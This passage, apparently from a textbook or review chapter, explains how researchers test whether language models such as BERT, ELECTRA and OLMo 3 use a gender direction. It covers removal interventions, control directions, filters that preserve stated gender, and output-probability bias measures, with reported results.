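A correlation cannot show that the model uses the gender direction. A researcher can test this by removing the direction while the model runs and checking whether its predictions change. Liang, Dufter and Schütze did this in BERT with a method called DensRay (*Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, 2020).

DensRay needs a list of gendered words labeled female or male, but the words don't have to form pairs. It looks for the direction q, of length 1, along which words of opposite gender are far apart and words of the same gender are close together. In its simplest form, q maximizes

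Σ (q · (v − w))² over pairs of opposite gender − Σ (q · (v − w))² over pairs of the same gender

When the two groups are the same size, the best direction is the one along which their means are furthest apart. Along any direction q, let V_f and V_m be the variances of the female and male words, and let D be the difference between their means. The average squared distance between a female word and a male one is V_f + V_m + D². The average squared distance between two words of the same gender is 2V_f for female words and 2V_m for male ones, which averages V_f + V_m. Subtracting this from the between-gender average leaves D². Liang, Dufter and Schütze used equal numbers of female and male examples and gave both sums the same weight, so their formula gives the mean difference, but in more steps than subtracting one mean from the other.

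They collected 5,000 occurrences of 46 gendered words from Wikipedia and computed one direction for each layer of BERT-base. As the model processed a new sentence, they removed each layer's direction from every token's vector at that layer before passing the vectors to the next layer. They tested the model on 320 sentences of the form "___ is a professor", one for each occupation, and recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the gap. For each sentence they subtracted the logarithm of the smaller probability from the logarithm of the larger, then averaged the differences over the occupations.

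| BERT-base | Average log-probability gap | Average probability of "he" | Average probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| DensRay direction removed | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| First principal component removed | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

A gap of 1.98 means the more likely pronoun was typically about 7.2 times as probable as the other, compared with about 1.4 times for a gap of 0.36. In BERT-large, the gap fell from 1.82 to 0.49. The model's general predictions hardly got worse, and BERT-base's average score on a standard set of language tasks went from 70.78 to 70.75.

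The measure ignores which pronoun is ahead, so it can't show whether the model still treats occupations differently, but two of the paper's examples can. Before the removal, "he" led by 1.86 for "professor" and "she" led by 1.19 for "dancer", a difference of 3.05 between the two occupations. After the removal, the difference fell to 0.57, but "he" still led by 0.36 for "professor" and "she" still led by 0.21 for "dancer".

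Association tests on the same models gave much less consistent results. In BERT-base, removing the direction reduced the effect size for science and the arts from 0.78 to 0.03 in one version of the test, but only from 0.81 to 0.41 in another. For careers and family, the effect size fell from 0.66 to 0.62 in the first version and from 1.04 to 0.36 in the second. An internal test would therefore have been a poor guide to the large change in the model's predictions.

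### Controls for an intervention

The principal component in the table came from PCA on the gendered words' vectors themselves, without subtracting the midpoint of each pair, so it need not represent gender. Yet removing it narrowed the gap almost as much as DensRay did. The component may happen to lie close to the gender direction in BERT, or removing any large component from every layer may make the model's predictions less certain and bring the probabilities of "he" and "she" closer together. Consistent with the second explanation, the combined probability of the two pronouns fell from 0.85 to 0.77 with this method but stayed about the same with DensRay.

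To tell these explanations apart, a researcher should repeat the intervention with directions unrelated to gender. As with explained variance, random directions make the test too easy to pass. In a 768-dimensional space, a random direction accounts on average for about 0.13% of a vector's squared length, so removing it will change almost nothing. Directions computed from pairs of neutral words are a better control, particularly if the vectors vary about as much along them as along the gender direction. If removing the gender direction closes 80% of the gap, and removing each of 100 neutral-word directions in turn never closes more than 10%, the effect is probably specific to gender.

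When a researcher adds a direction instead of removing one, a random vector of the same length is a fairer control, because adding either vector disturbs the model by the same amount. The study of image-processing models described earlier included this control when it turned male answers into female ones. Cyberey and colleagues tested removal in text-only GPT-style models. It almost eliminated the difference between female and male answers in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only halved it in Llama-3.1-8B. The partial effect in Llama suggests that the direction matters but that the model can also reach the same answer in other ways, as the experiments on static vectors would lead us to expect.

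Interventions can also affect decisions less directly tied to pronouns. Ravfogel and colleagues applied their repeated removal to BERT's vectors for biographies, training up to 300 gender classifiers in turn, and then trained a new classifier to predict each person's occupation. For each occupation, they compared how often this classifier was right for women and for men. The root-mean-square gap across occupations fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Overall accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. This is useful evidence that the gender information contributed to biased decisions, but the procedure removed far more than one direction and also discarded information about people's jobs.

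### Keeping the gender that the text states

A model that had lost all information about gender could still pass the he–she test. It would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", but also after "My sister is a nurse, and". General language tests are unlikely to reveal this, since few of the words in them depend on anyone's gender.

Limisiewicz and Mareček checked for this loss using their probes for occupational bias and stated gender. They rotated the vectors and tried two filters. The first removes all the coordinates that carry the bias, while the second spares those that matter more for stated gender. They measured bias by how much revealing a neutral noun, such as "nurse", shifts the balance between "he" and "she". They then hid a pronoun in each of 8,908 paragraphs, most of which give the person's name, and tested whether the models could restore it. The table shows the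 results of filtering only the last layer of BERT-base and of ELECTRA, another BERT-style model.

| Model and filter | Bias (mean squared shift) | Male pronouns correct | Female pronouns correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, original | 0.504 | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| BERT-base, bias removed | 0.136 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| BERT-base, bias removed but stated gender kept | 0.184 | 73.4% | 58.4% |
| ELECTRA, original | 0.367 | 68.0% | 62.4% |
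| ELECTRA, bias removed | 0.124 | 73.1% | 28.0% |
| ELECTRA, bias removed but stated gender kept | 0.186 | 75.7% | 64.2% |

Removing the bias coordinates from ELECTRA cut the measured bias by two-thirds. It also made the model much worse at restoring female pronouns and slightly better at restoring male ones, as if "he" had become its default. The bias measure alone would not have revealed this problem. Keeping the coordinates for stated gender solved it in ELECTRA but reduced the measured bias less. In BERT-base, keeping them helped only a little, so bias and stated gender are not always easy to separate.

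A filter that works on a single direction has the same problem, because "she" and "nurse" can both have components along it. An intervention study should therefore report how well the model uses stated gender before and after the change, separately for women and men. ELECTRA's overall accuracy fell from 65.2% to 50.6%, but its accuracy on female pronouns fell by more than half, so the overall figure alone would have hidden much of the failure.

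### Measuring the output directly

Researchers concerned with behaviour can examine what the model predicts or writes instead of its vectors. In 2019, Kurita and colleagues proposed a measure for BERT-style models that compares the probabilities of gendered words in a blank. Delobelle and colleagues report that BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615 in "___ is a doctor", but part of that may reflect a general preference for "he" at the start of a sentence. To correct for this, Kurita and colleagues divided each probability by its value when the occupation is also hidden, then took the logarithm. Bartl and colleagues later adopted the same correction.

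Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20 in "___ is a librarian", and 0.75 and 0.15 when "librarian" is also hidden. The corrected scores are ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for "he" and ln(0.20/0.15) = 0.29 for "she". The occupation therefore shifts the prediction towards women, even though "he" is still three times as likely.

Whether to apply this correction depends on the research question. The corrected score isolates the effect of the word "librarian", much as comparing occupations on the gender direction does. But it hides the model's general preference for "he", which users will see in its text. Delobelle and colleagues mention an earlier study of a Dutch model that counted this general preference as the bias. Reporting both the original and corrected probabilities avoids having to choose.

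Limisiewicz and Mareček used a closely related measure on 104 neutral nouns in three models. "Housekeeper", "nurse" and "receptionist" shifted the pronoun most towards "she", and "carpenter", "firefighter" and "farmer" most towards "he". Two of the three models associated "salesperson" with women, although it is a mostly male job according to labor figures. Getting these results did not require a gender direction, a choice of layer or a decision about where to set zero.

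Longer texts can reveal differences that a single pronoun cannot. In October 2026, Gadhia and colleagues published a study of stories written by the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model and by the same model after each of three further stages of training. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third, so most of the rise came with the first stage. If the base model's stories had a 50% chance of a female character, the chance after the third stage would be about 76%.

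The researchers also checked whether the text used for the first of the later stages could explain the increase. The increase is not accounted for by the frequency of female words, which was only 7.7% higher than that of male words, or by the mentions of the 15 occupations, most of which were associated with men.

When the prompt stated the character's gender, training increased the variety of content more in stories about men than in stories about women. The increase for men was 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For women, it was 0.27 standard deviations after the first of the later stages and no longer significant after the other two. Projection scores for "nurse" or "engineer" would not have predicted this difference.

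Output measures have their own sources of error. Because 15.9% of the stories with a stated gender were in the first person without gendered pronouns, Gadhia and colleagues used another language model to identify each character's gender. It agreed with the stated gender in 90.5% of cases, chose the other gender in 5.5% and found no gender in 4.0%. If that model tended to guess from the occupation when other clues were missing, the stories would look more stereotyped than they were. Model settings can also change the results. Cao and colleagues found that raising GPT-2's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative text from 4.6% to 15.6% on five prompts.

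An output measure captures everything that affects the answer, including nonlinear information and information outside the gender direction, and it works on closed models. But it covers only the prompts the researcher tries, and it cannot show where in the model a difference arises. Vectors can reveal an association those prompts miss, such as the one An and colleagues found for "physician", where the predictions showed no bias. Researchers can also intervene on the vectors, and of these approaches, only intervention tests whether a particular direction causes the behavior.

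OLMo 3 would be a good model for testing whether the scores reflect biased behaviour, because its developers have released the model from every stage of training. A researcher could calculate average scores for the same 15 occupations at all four stages and compare them with the share of female characters in the stories. If the scores moved towards the female end as that share grew, removing the gender direction at each stage would test whether it was responsible for the increase in female characters.
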